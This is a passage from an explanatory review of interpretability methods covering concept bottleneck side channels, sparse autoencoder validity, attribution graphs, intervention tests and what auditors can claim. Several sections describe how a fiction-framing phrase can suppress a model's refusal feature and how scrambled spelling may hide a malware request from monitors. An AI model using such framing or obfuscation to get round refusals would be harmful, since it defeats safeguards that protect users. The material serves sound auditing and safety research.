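The standard MPI3D model also kept information unrelated to the task. Its concept components reduced uncertainty about vertical position by 7.4%, while those of the minimal models didn't reduce it at any penalty strength.

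As future work, the paper suggests adding another component for task information that the concepts lack, which would be a side channel. That information would then move out of the components named after concepts and into a remainder that researchers can measure. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of benign leakage applies in both cases, but an auditor can switch off the side channel and count how many answers change.

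### Correct concepts based on the wrong evidence

A concept score can also be right for the wrong reason. The network that computes it from the image is as opaque as any other and does not count as part of the side channel.

In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) covered the regions of a bird photograph that showed certain concepts, and the model's scores for several of those concepts went up. Two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, but the model still predicted the correct species.

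To study how a network arrives at its concepts, they examine its filters, which are units that respond to visual patterns. They sort filters with similar activity into 16 groups and calculate two scores. Group coherence is high when the filters in a group all respond mainly to the same concept. Concept coverage is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group. If ten filters are relevant to wing colour and four are in its main group, coverage for that concept is 0.4. The concept integrity score combines the two:

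integrity = √(coherence × coverage)

On the birds, a concept embedding model had better concept and task accuracy than a standard bottleneck but lower integrity, 0.36 compared with the bottleneck's 0.50. The same happened on a collection of animal photographs, though not on CelebA. Training with a penalty that encourages separate groups of filters raised integrity on all three collections, to 0.62 on the birds.

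Huang and colleagues then covered the backgrounds of the photographs. The next table gives the relative drop in the number of correct answers.

| Model | Birds | Animals | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 44.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% |
| Concept embeddings | 48.5% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| Trained for integrity | 41.5% | 28.6% | 30.4% |

Concept accuracy fell by only about 3% to 6%, so the models' answers depended on the background much more than their concept accuracy would suggest. This may be partly because an answer can depend on many concepts at once, so a few new mistakes can change it.

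The integrity score is a weaker guide than these direct tests. It falls from 0.69 to 0.38 for the same training method when the number of groups rises from 8 to 64. A high score also doesn't prove that the filters respond to the right part of the image, because they could be responding to a background that often accompanies the concept. Each result comes from one training run, and Huang and colleagues say they found associations, not proof that integrity causes the better behaviour.

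### A dictionary can reconstruct activations with the wrong features

Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. Suppose a language model represents two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they usually occur together, each with a strength of 3. The activation is then (3, 3). A dictionary could learn the single direction (0.71, 0.71) and rebuild the activation with a strength of about 4.2. The error would be almost zero, but the dictionary would have merged two features into one.

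Researchers can't normally check for this because they don't know a language model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and average number active, then looked for a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) to each true feature.

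In the simplest version, all the true features were equally common. Three kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 true features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3. A fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK fixes the number of active features for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit left TopK fewer alternative solutions.

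TopK also did poorly when some features were much rarer than others, as in real models. It found 43% of the true features, and the other three found 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and found mainly the most common features.

The experiment shows that four dictionaries can have almost the same error and differ greatly in how many true features they contain. These SAEs left about 30% of the variance unexplained, so the experiment doesn't show that a dictionary with a very small error would have the wrong features too. The artificial features were also independent of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder.

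### How well do random features perform?

Korznikov and colleagues next trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting what they could learn. One version froze the feature directions at random values, so training affected only when each feature activated. Another froze the encoder weights at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, training could adjust the feature directions, but each had to stay close to its random starting point.

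The table compares BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a topic or sentiment; guessing would score about 0.50. Editing measures whether changing the features for "Paris", for example, can change the country the model associates with it without changing the language.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
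| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe each feature and tested whether the description predicted when the feature was active. The predictions were correct 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one that stayed near its random start. A feature can therefore have a good description even when training has barely changed its direction.

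Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones. Their summary compares the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each test, and no single version in the table matches it on every test. In all 30 comparisons on the two models, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

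"Near random" also allows some learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length in a new direction (1 − 0.8²). Requiring a similarity of 0.95 reduces this to about 10%. Probing and editing scores then fell only to 0.64 and 0.68, so this room to learn doesn't explain most of the performance.

The results are strong evidence that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found the features a model uses, but much weaker evidence that training adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. They did not test transcoders.

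### Names that are too broad or partly wrong

A feature that contributes to the computation can still have a misleading name. Ameisen and colleagues usually name a feature by looking at text that activates it. To understand how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, they also recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

This gave them much more precise descriptions. One kind of feature represents adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, in either order, which gives an answer ending in 5. This covers 200 of the 10,000 sums. The name "addition" would be true of the feature but 50 times too broad, and it would leave out the final digits, which matter for the answer.

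A more precise name may still not predict everything a feature does. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it were adding final digits of 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise give an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

Some features respond to unrelated things. To explain how the 18-layer model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport with "basketball", Ameisen and colleagues place several features in a group named after him. One of these responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They include it because its response to Jordan matters for this prompt, but the group's name leaves out its stronger response to "synergy".

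The replacement and completeness scores don't depend on feature names, so a badly named feature still counts as explained. Ameisen and colleagues also draw simplified diagrams that leave out necessary but less interesting features, such as one for "this is a math problem". They deliberately do not measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain.

### Features that are off

An attribution graph includes only active features. Most inactive features have nothing to do with the prompt, but a feature can also be inactive because something suppressed it.

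Suppose a feature that makes a model refuse a request has a threshold of 1. A harmful word in the prompt adds 3 to the feature's input, and a phrase that makes the request look like fiction subtracts 2.5. The total is 0.5, so the feature stays off and the model complies. Without the phrase, the feature would be active and the model would refuse.

The graph for this prompt has no node for the refusal feature, so it has no edge linking that feature to the phrase that suppressed it. The graph would show how the model wrote its answer but not why the model didn't refuse. This can happen even if the transcoder reconstructs every activation perfectly and leaves no error term. A researcher could find the missing step by comparing this graph with one for the same request without the phrase, but would first have to suspect that the phrase mattered.

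### Why attention moved the information

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed and don't explain them, which can affect even a graph that looks clear. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has little influence on the output "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

For other prompts, the omitted part is what a researcher most wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this edge shows only that the model copied the name, not how it found the right one to copy.

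Their method explains the scores behind an attention pattern. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which gives every earlier token a score and takes more information from tokens with higher scores. The score depends on the residual stream at two tokens, the one that receives information and the one that supplies it. If SAEs split both into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

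score = Σ xᵢ · yⱼ · w(i,j) + terms with biases and errors

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are feature strengths at the receiving and supplying tokens, and w(i,j) is the head's weight for that pair of features. If "expects a name" has a strength of 2, "name of an aunt or uncle" has a strength of 3, and their weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate each head's contribution to each edge. This is difficult when two features are many layers apart. If each layer has ten heads and can also be skipped, there are 11⁴ = 14,641 routes through four layers. They avoid this problem by placing SAE features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer.

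For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the calculation of those heads' scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead.

Another case depended almost entirely on attention. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" led to the answer, and the small differences between the graphs didn't explain why the answers differed. But different attention heads had carried the information, one set responding when the colour fitted the fruit and another when it didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

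Attention is still partly unexplained because the method explains each token's score, but the attention a token receives depends on how its score compares with the others. If "Sally" scores 5 and the only other token scores 3, "Sally" receives 88% of the attention. If the other token scores 6 instead, "Sally" receives only 27%. Researchers still have to investigate by hand why other tokens scored low.

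Error terms also appear in the attention score, because each token's residual stream has one, and they multiply with features and with each other. Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku, when given a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, attended to the option marked by "correct answer" features. They could not fully trace how it had identified the correct answer, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. With SAEs at every layer, effects through MLPs are also no longer linear, so the edges may describe only the prompt being analysed.

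### The same gaps in both kinds of explanation

Concept models and sparse dictionaries can leave computation unexplained in three places, and measuring the remainder covers only the first row of this table.

| Where the computation is | Concept model | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| In the remainder | Side channel | Error term |
| Under a name | Leakage in a score or embedding | A merged or badly named feature |
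| Outside both | How the image produced the concept score | Attention scores and suppressed features |

Information can also move from one row to another. For example, it can move from a side channel into the concept scores, which is why Debot and Marra rounded those scores. A dictionary can reduce its error by learning a direction that merges two features. In both cases, the remainder gets smaller but the names become less accurate.

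Such errors are easier to find in concept models because people define the concepts before training and can label new examples to check them. New inputs can show that a feature's name is too broad, but no list of true features exists for a real language model.

### Why some researchers still find the features useful

Ameisen and colleagues accept that their labels are imperfect but say they can still find significant structure in the graphs. Their main evidence comes from changing features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. This supports the links between features but not their labels, because the correlation would be the same if the features had different names.

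Kamath and colleagues' work gives another reason to continue. Their original graph for "Aunt Sally" was incomplete, but it showed which edge needed explaining, so they could look for the attention heads behind it and test their explanation on the model.

Schoen and colleagues report that concept models can match the best image-classification results on commonly used datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision. If so, removing irrelevant concepts need not reduce accuracy, at least on those datasets.

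Korznikov and colleagues propose using their restricted SAEs as a standard comparison. If a new dictionary clearly outperformed them, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features. How much evidence a user needs depends on the purpose. A feature near its random starting point can still be useful for finding text about deadlines if its description reliably predicts when it is active. Claiming that the model uses this feature to reason about deadlines also requires evidence about the model's computation.

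## Do interventions on the explained part still have the predicted effect?

When someone changes a concept or a feature, the side channel or error terms usually keep their values from the original input. Those values may be inconsistent with the changed concept or feature.

Suppose an X-ray model predicts severe arthritis when this total is positive:

total = spur score + side channel

The spur score is 2 if the model detects a bone spur and −2 if it doesn't. For one patient, the model detects a spur and the side channel contributes 3, so the total is 5. A radiologist sees that the spur is an artefact and changes the spur score to −2. The total falls to 1, and the model still predicts severe arthritis.

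The correction lowered the total by 4, as the formula predicts, but it didn't change the answer. Whether this is a fault depends on what the side channel responded to. If it detected real damage that the model has no concept for, the answer may be right. If it responded to the same artefact, the radiologist has corrected the artefact's effect on the concept but not its effect on the side channel.

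### Updating the side channel after a correction

Marcou and colleagues designed the Res-SCBM, a model whose side channel can change when a person corrects a concept. For each image, the model predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution over all concept scores and side-channel units, with an average and a variance for each and a covariance for every pair. A positive covariance between the spur score and a side-channel unit means that if the true spur score is lower than predicted, the unit should probably be lower too.

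A correction then counts as new evidence about the side channel. If μ stands for the predicted averages, Σ for the variances and covariances, c for the concept scores and z for the side channel, the side channel's new average is:

μ_z + Σ_zc · Σ_cc⁻¹ · (corrected c − μ_c)

With one concept and one unit, the two Σ terms reduce to the covariance divided by the variance of the concept score. In the X-ray example, suppose this variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.8. Changing the spur score from 2 to −2 moves the side channel's average to:

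3 + (0.8 / 1) · (−2 − 2) = −0.2

The total is −2 − 0.2 = −2.2, so the model no longer predicts severe arthritis. With a covariance of zero, the side channel would stay at 3 and the model would still predict severe arthritis. In this example, any covariance above 0.25 changes the prediction.

The real model also samples the scores and units from the distribution and turns each into 0 or 1 before a linear formula computes the answer.

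Each covariance applies to a single image and can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which limits how much a correction can change the side channel. If the model is nearly certain about a side-channel unit, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the covariance is at most 0.1 and the correction moves the unit by at most 0.4. Marcou and colleagues point out that a concept and a side-channel unit can rise and fall together across images even when their covariance within each image is small. The side channel could then hold a copy of the concept that barely responds to a correction.

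The update can also go wrong because it relies on learned correlations. Bone spurs and narrowed joints often occur together, so lowering the spur score to correct for an artefact could weaken the side channel's evidence of narrowing, even if the narrowing is visible in the X-ray. The low-overlap models described earlier are instead designed to leave nothing in the side channel that a correction would need to update.

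### How much does the update help?

Marcou and colleagues tested their model with 20 side-channel units on the full and shortened concept lists for birds and animals. The table compares it with a concept embedding model and with a stochastic concept bottleneck model, which uses the same kind of Gaussian distribution but has no side channel. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers before any corrections.

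| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model without a side channel | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

The side channel adds 19 percentage points on the short bird list and 23 on the short animal list, but at most one point on the full lists. After the researchers corrected all 22 bird concepts, the Res-SCBM was right more than 90% of the time. The true concepts alone support only 84.9% accuracy, so the model combined the corrections with other information from its side channel.

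These figures don't show how much updating the side channel contributes. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical model whose side channel stays fixed after a correction, and the main comparisons don't include one. The concept embedding model is the closest substitute, because a correction to it only selects between vectors already computed from the image. On the short bird list, the Res-SCBM did better than the concept embedding model after a few corrections and slightly worse after all of them, but the two models also differ in other ways.

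Another experiment suggests that training matters more than the update. Marcou and colleagues added a loss that penalises wrong answers when all concepts have their true values, similar to the one Espinosa Zarlenga proposed. Without this loss, a model with 20 side-channel units still responded to corrections, but one with 500 units hardly responded at all, even though its side channel could still update. With the loss, both models responded strongly and about equally. Debot and Marra's SIS regularisation also changes the training and made corrections more effective.

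### Why corrections can fail on unfamiliar images

A radiologist's corrections should be most valuable when an image is poor but still readable. In a strict bottleneck, they can fully make up for the poor image, because once she has set every concept, the answer formula receives the same numbers whether the scan was clear or noisy.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* on the bird photographs with the full list of concepts. When they added "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered parts of an image very dark or very bright, a strict bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 14.4%. After they corrected every concept, its accuracy was 98.0% on both the clean and the noisy photographs.

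Models with a side channel did not recover in this way. The side channel still receives the noisy image after the corrections, and it may produce values unlike any from training. If the side channel in the X-ray example normally stays between −3 and 3 but reaches 12 on a noisy scan, several corrected concepts together may not outweigh it. The researchers call this leakage poisoning and found it in models with a separate side channel and in concept embedding models.

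They also propose a minimum standard for corrections, called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that uses only those concepts. For example, if that classifier can reach 76% accuracy from the true values of nine animal concepts, a model with all nine corrected should reach at least 76% even on noisy images, because that accuracy is possible without the image.

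Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use the side information only when the image looks familiar. It gives each concept a fixed presence vector and a fixed absence vector, which are the same for every image, and adds an image-specific part to each:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H) · image-specific part

H is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. If the model gives bone spurs a probability of 0.99, H is about 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of the image-specific part. At a probability of 0.8 it keeps 28%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. This makes sense because concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images. An extra loss term also trains MixCEM to answer from the fixed parts alone.

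On noisy images, MixCEM gained far more from corrections than the other models that can use information outside their concepts. Its largest improvement over concept embeddings was about 48%, on animal images with a shortened concept list. It usually met the minimum standard, except on CIFAR-10 and for part of the CelebA test. On clean images, its accuracy was at most about two percentage points below the best concept model's.

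These results also held when the researchers blurred, shrank or rotated the images. They also trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. With all concepts set to their true values, MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by about 31 percentage points on a score for ranking positive cases above negative ones. But the concept embedding model had trouble learning this task, and MixCEM led the next-best models by only 3 and 7 points.

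Concepts still need to be corrected, however. With noise in 5% of the pixels and a shortened concept list, MixCEM named 29.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 24.1% for concept embeddings. Both named about 74% correctly on clean photographs. When the concept list was incomplete, MixCEM didn't always return to its clean-image accuracy even after correction. Nobody can correct a concept that damage to the image has made unreadable, so in that case some of the harmful information may still get through.

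The uncertainty gate probably works best for damage that makes the concepts themselves hard to predict. If a new scanner added a mark that changed the image-specific part but left the bone-spur prediction confident, H would stay low and MixCEM would keep using the misleading information. The researchers tested something similar with photographs in which the background matched the species during training but not afterwards. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than an embedding model trained to respond to corrections. MixCEM's fixed vectors may explain this better than the gate does, because they force the model to learn something that works without the background.

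### When the remainder selects the formula

A correction can also leave the wrong formula in place. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) gives a model several readable formulas, called experts. A selector chooses one based on the input, and that formula computes the answer from the predicted concepts. This resembles the Concept Memory Reasoner described earlier, but the formulas can be linear or use any operations the user understands, such as multiplication or a square root.

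Suppose such a model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 with two formulas:

- Formula A: grade = 1 + 1.5 · spurs
- Formula B: grade = 2.5 + 0.2 · spurs

An artefact makes the model detect spurs and also leads the selector to choose formula B, so the grade is 2.7. When the radiologist corrects the concept by setting spurs to 0, the grade falls only to 2.5, because the artefact still leads the selector to choose formula B. With formula A, the grade would have been 1.

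Noise in the image creates the same problem. The selector and the concept predictor both receive the image, so noise can change which formula the selector chooses, and correcting every concept would not restore the original choice.

De Santis and colleagues argue that the model is still transparent because it has few enough formulas for a person to check them all. From the two formulas above, the radiologist knows in advance that removing a spur lowers the grade by either 0.2 or 1.5, as long as the selector picks only one formula. She could not read such limits from a side channel of hundreds of unlabelled numbers. Mixing more linear formulas lets the model fit more complicated relationships, but gives her more possible effects to consider.

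### Testing a language model's features

Researchers usually intervene on a language model to check whether their explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues test their attribution graphs by changing features in the original model.

In the intervention test, researchers first calculate how changing a feature would alter the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers. They hold those outputs at the altered values, then run the later layers. They also keep the attention patterns from the original prompt, so the test doesn't show how the change would have affected attention.

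Some of the predictions are almost certain to succeed. Suppose the graph shows that feature A strengthens feature B, which strengthens feature C. The edge from A to B is a linear calculation based on A's write direction, B's read direction and the fixed attention patterns. The intervention uses the same directions and patterns, so weakening A will nearly always weaken B. Checking whether C also weakens is more informative, because to reach C the change must pass through parts of the original model that the transcoder only approximates.

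This affects how much weight to give the rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another feature and the effect of removing it. Ameisen and colleagues calculated it over 20 prompts, removing each feature over a range of three layers. Some of the agreement probably comes from direct edges that the test could hardly have contradicted. The calculation used the absolute size of each effect because influence scores have no sign, so it shows that the graph ranks the strength of effects fairly well, but not whether it correctly predicts which features become stronger or weaker.

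### How quickly do the predictions get worse?

A stricter test applies the same intervention to the local replacement model and the original model, then compares the effects at each later layer. Ameisen and colleagues subtract the activations without the intervention from those with it, which gives one vector for the predicted change and one for the actual change.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two vectors p and q both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is:

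‖p − q‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4

A prediction of the right size would therefore have this error if it pointed about 37 degrees away from the actual change. This is much better than chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, but it is already a substantial error after one layer.

An intervention's actual effect can differ from the predicted one partly because the error term is fixed. Suppose an MLP's output in one direction is 10, the transcoder reconstructs 8, and the error is 2. A change in an earlier layer lowers the true output to 7 and the reconstruction to 4. The local replacement model matched the original model exactly before the change, but it still adds the old error of 2, so it now predicts 6 instead of 7. The next layer receives this wrong input and may add an error of its own.

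Ameisen and colleagues found that the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the predicted change became gradually less accurate, but its size could become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. They suspect the fixed normalisation denominators cause this. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model also doubles the denominator, so the next component receives an input of normal size. The local replacement model still divides by the old value, so it passes on an input twice as large.

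Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but did not predict the effects of interventions better, and the directions they predicted were slightly less accurate. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions. Their squared error was lower one layer after the intervention but grew somewhat faster over several layers.

Interventions mostly worked as expected in the case studies, which seems to conflict with these results, but the case studies were easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of features together, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. They then checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction, but not how far they moved. They describe this validation as very coarse and say their circuits may be accurate only at that level.

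### Strong interventions and self-repair

Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the answer. In many experiments, Ameisen and colleagues had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength. In the "DAG" example, reversing the feature for writing an A in the second position had little effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its original strength did change it. Part of the reason is that this feature was the only one in its group, while other groups contained as many as six.

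How far a feature must be pushed to change the model's answer can indicate how much support the answer gets from elsewhere. Suppose a model scores "DAG" 4 points above the next-best answer, with 1 point coming from one feature and 3 from everything else. Setting the feature to zero leaves a lead of 3, and reversing it leaves a lead of 2. The answer changes only if the feature is set below −3 times its original strength. The remaining support may come from error terms or from features the researcher didn't include in the group.

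A very strong intervention is also harder to interpret. It can produce activations that never occur in normal use, so the response may be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary prompts.

Self-repair causes the opposite mistake, in which an important feature appears unimportant. Suppose feature A adds 3 points to the score for "Austin" and also suppresses feature B. When a researcher removes A, B becomes active and adds 2.5 points, so the score falls by only 0.5. The researcher could not have foreseen this from the attribution graph, because B was inactive and had no node. Ameisen and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction as one reason why an intervention might have less effect than the graph predicts.

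The concept models described here have less opportunity for self-repair than language models do. In an ordinary side-channel model, only the final formula responds to a corrected concept, so someone who knows the formula and the side channel's value can calculate exactly what a correction will do. In a language model, many layers may respond to an intervention before the model produces its output.

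### Do the effects of several features add up?

People who steer a model often measure each feature's effect separately, then change many features together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the separate effects predict the combined one. They chose the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token, removed different subsets of them, and measured a behaviour such as how strongly the model preferred the correct verb form. They kept the rest of the activation fixed, including the SAE's error term.

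Suppose a later component adds 4 points to an answer's score only when features A and B are both active. The score is 4 with both features and 0 otherwise. When both are active, removing either one lowers the score by 4 points. Adding the two effects suggests that removing both would lower it by 8 points, but it also falls by only 4.

Ma and colleagues measure this with the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR). They fit the formula that best predicts the behaviour by adding up a fixed effect for each feature. The SAR is the share of the variance that this formula doesn't explain. In the example, the four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 4, with a variance of 3. The best such formula predicts −1, 1, 1 and 3. Each prediction is off by 1, so the average squared error is 1 and the SAR is 1/3. A formula with an extra term for the pair would predict all four scores perfectly.

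The study covered six behaviours in three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Many of the SARs were small, and separate effects alone ranked the combinations almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding terms for pairs raised this to 0.996. The SAE's features also combined more simply than other directions covering the same part of the activation. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median SAR was about 0.02 for SAE features and 0.12 for the other directions.

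Separate effects predicted the results of steering much less reliably. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its responses to 1,400 exam questions. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.587 using separate effects and 0.779 using pairs, which still left about 39% of the variance unexplained. The size of a change also seems to matter. When they removed only half of each feature's contribution in the earlier experiments, the effects became more additive in eight of nine cases. This is another reason to be cautious about interventions at several times a feature's normal strength.

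They also tested whether SAEs with smaller errors make combined effects easier to predict. They compared six SAEs at one layer of Gemma-3 1B, with 1,800 measurements per behaviour. The table gives rank correlations with how often predictions from the separate effects had the wrong direction of change.

| Behaviour | Fraction of variance unexplained | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | −0.08 | 0.27 |
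| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Choosing which of two people receives something | −0.01 | 0.40 |

The values in the middle column are close to zero or slightly negative. They would be clearly positive if better reconstruction made the predictions more reliable, so a small error term is not evidence that changes to several features will combine predictably.

The comparison is limited because the researchers subtract features from the true activation and never replace it with the SAE's reconstruction, so a poor reconstruction can do little harm in this test. The SAR and the wrong predictions also come from the same fitted formulas and test combinations, so some correlation between them is likely. The result covers only six SAEs at one point in a small model.

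### An effect doesn't rule out other causes

If correcting a concept or suppressing a feature changes the answer, that concept or feature can affect the answer on that input. The side channel or error term may still matter just as much. Suppose the side channel in the first X-ray example had contributed 1 instead of 3. The correction would have lowered the total to −1 and changed the answer, even though the side channel still contributed to the total. For a patient with a side-channel value of 3, the same correction would not have changed the answer.

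An unchanged answer is just as easy to misread. Researchers can separate the effects of the explained part and the remainder by changing each alone and then both together. The table shows these changes for the original patient, with −1 replacing the side channel's value.

| Spur score | Side channel | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | severe |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | severe |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | severe |
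| −2 | −1 | −3 | not severe |

As with the two error nodes described earlier, neither change alone has a visible effect. Either part is enough to keep the prediction at "severe", and only the last row shows this.

In a language model, the experimenter must also choose whether later components can respond to a change or stay fixed. In the "Austin" example, feature A has a direct effect of 3 points if feature B stays off, but a total effect of 0.5 points if B can respond. The direct effect describes what A contributed on the original prompt. Someone who plans to suppress A in a deployed model needs the total effect, because B will respond there.

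## Which audit and safety claims can rest on the explained part?

An auditor who can read only part of a model can still answer some questions about it. Whether the readable part is enough depends on the kind of claim the auditor wants to make:

- A contribution claim is that a concept or feature affects the answer, for example that the bone-spur score can raise the arthritis grade.
- A main-reason claim is that certain concepts or features account for most of the answer.
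- An absence claim is that the model does not do something, for example that it never uses the type of X-ray scanner.

An auditor can show that a concept contributes to the output with an intervention alone. If changing the bone-spur score changes the grade, the score affects the grade whatever the side channel contains. A claim that the explained part is the main reason for an output compares that part with everything else, so the auditor also has to measure its share of the effect. A claim that something is absent covers the whole model, so the auditor has to either limit what the unexplained part can do or search it.

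The explained part can disprove a claim that a model ignores some information, but it can't establish one. If a model has a concept for portable scanners and gives it a large weight, the claim that the model ignores the scanner is false. If the model has no such concept, the side channel may still carry the information.

### Auditing an X-ray model

Suppose an auditor tests an arthritis model with a side channel on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from a portable scanner. The auditor first reverses the bone-spur score on every X-ray. This changes 240 answers, which is enough to support the claim that the score contributes to the model's answers.

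Holding the side channel constant changes 100 of the 1,000 answers, so SIS is 90%. The model answers "severe" for 200 patients whether or not the side channel is held constant, so two unrelated sets of answers would agree for 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of patients. An SIS well above 68% supports the claim that the concepts together account for most answers on these X-rays. It doesn't show that bone spurs are the main reason, and the claim may not hold for an individual patient.

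The auditor can't conclude from the high SIS that the model ignores the scanner, because the apparent support for that claim disappears when we separate the X-rays by scanner.

| Scanner | X-rays | Answers that change without the side channel | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Fixed | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

The side channel has a much larger effect on portable scans. It may respond to the scanner, or to real damage that is more common in patients too ill to reach the fixed machine. X-raying some patients on both machines would help separate these explanations, because each patient's knee would be the same in both images.

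Equal shares in the two rows would not have proved the absence claim either, because information about the scanner could change the model's confidence without changing an answer, or leak into the concept scores.

As described earlier, MixCEM outperformed an embedding model on photographs with misleading backgrounds, which suggests that such cues can matter in practice. Once the researchers had corrected every listed concept, the background could affect the answer only through the image-specific vectors. We can't tell how much of the gap the background caused, because the two models also differ in other ways.

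### Auditing an attribution graph

In the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a researcher can test whether the "Texas" features contribute to "Austin" by suppressing them in the original model. If "Austin" becomes less likely, the features do contribute, and the graph's error nodes don't weaken that conclusion.

The claim that the named features are the main reason for "Austin" is harder to support, because the most readable version, with 21 features grouped by a person, had a replacement score of only 0.30.

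The graph covers one prompt, so even with no error nodes it couldn't show that something is absent from the model, such as an association between Dallas and a harmful instruction.

Error nodes limit what an auditor can claim, as in the scrambled malware request from Ameisen and colleagues. A researcher could suppress the refusal-related features to test whether they contribute to the refusal, but the error nodes on the scrambled words hide what activated those features.

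The model may have refused because the request was for malware or because the spelling was strange. Scrambling a harmless request in the same way could help distinguish these explanations. If the model refused that too, the spelling alone might be enough to cause a refusal. This test uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't require explaining the error nodes.

If the model answers the harmless request, the auditor has better evidence that it recognised the harmful content, but still can't claim that it will refuse every scrambled request. Another way of scrambling the words might hide the content from the model as well as from the transcoder.

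Ameisen and colleagues say they identified interesting mechanisms in their case studies despite the error nodes, and they describe the circuits as partial. This is consistent with contribution claims. The malware example is a problem mainly for someone who wants to fully explain the refusal or guarantee that it will happen again.

Even if a circuit had no error nodes, an auditor who looked for a single feature could miss some instances of a concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature was active in only some of the contexts. A search for one "malware" feature could similarly miss requests that activate other, narrower features.

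### Does the error term contain information about harmful intent?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help detect harmful requests. They compared these features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.

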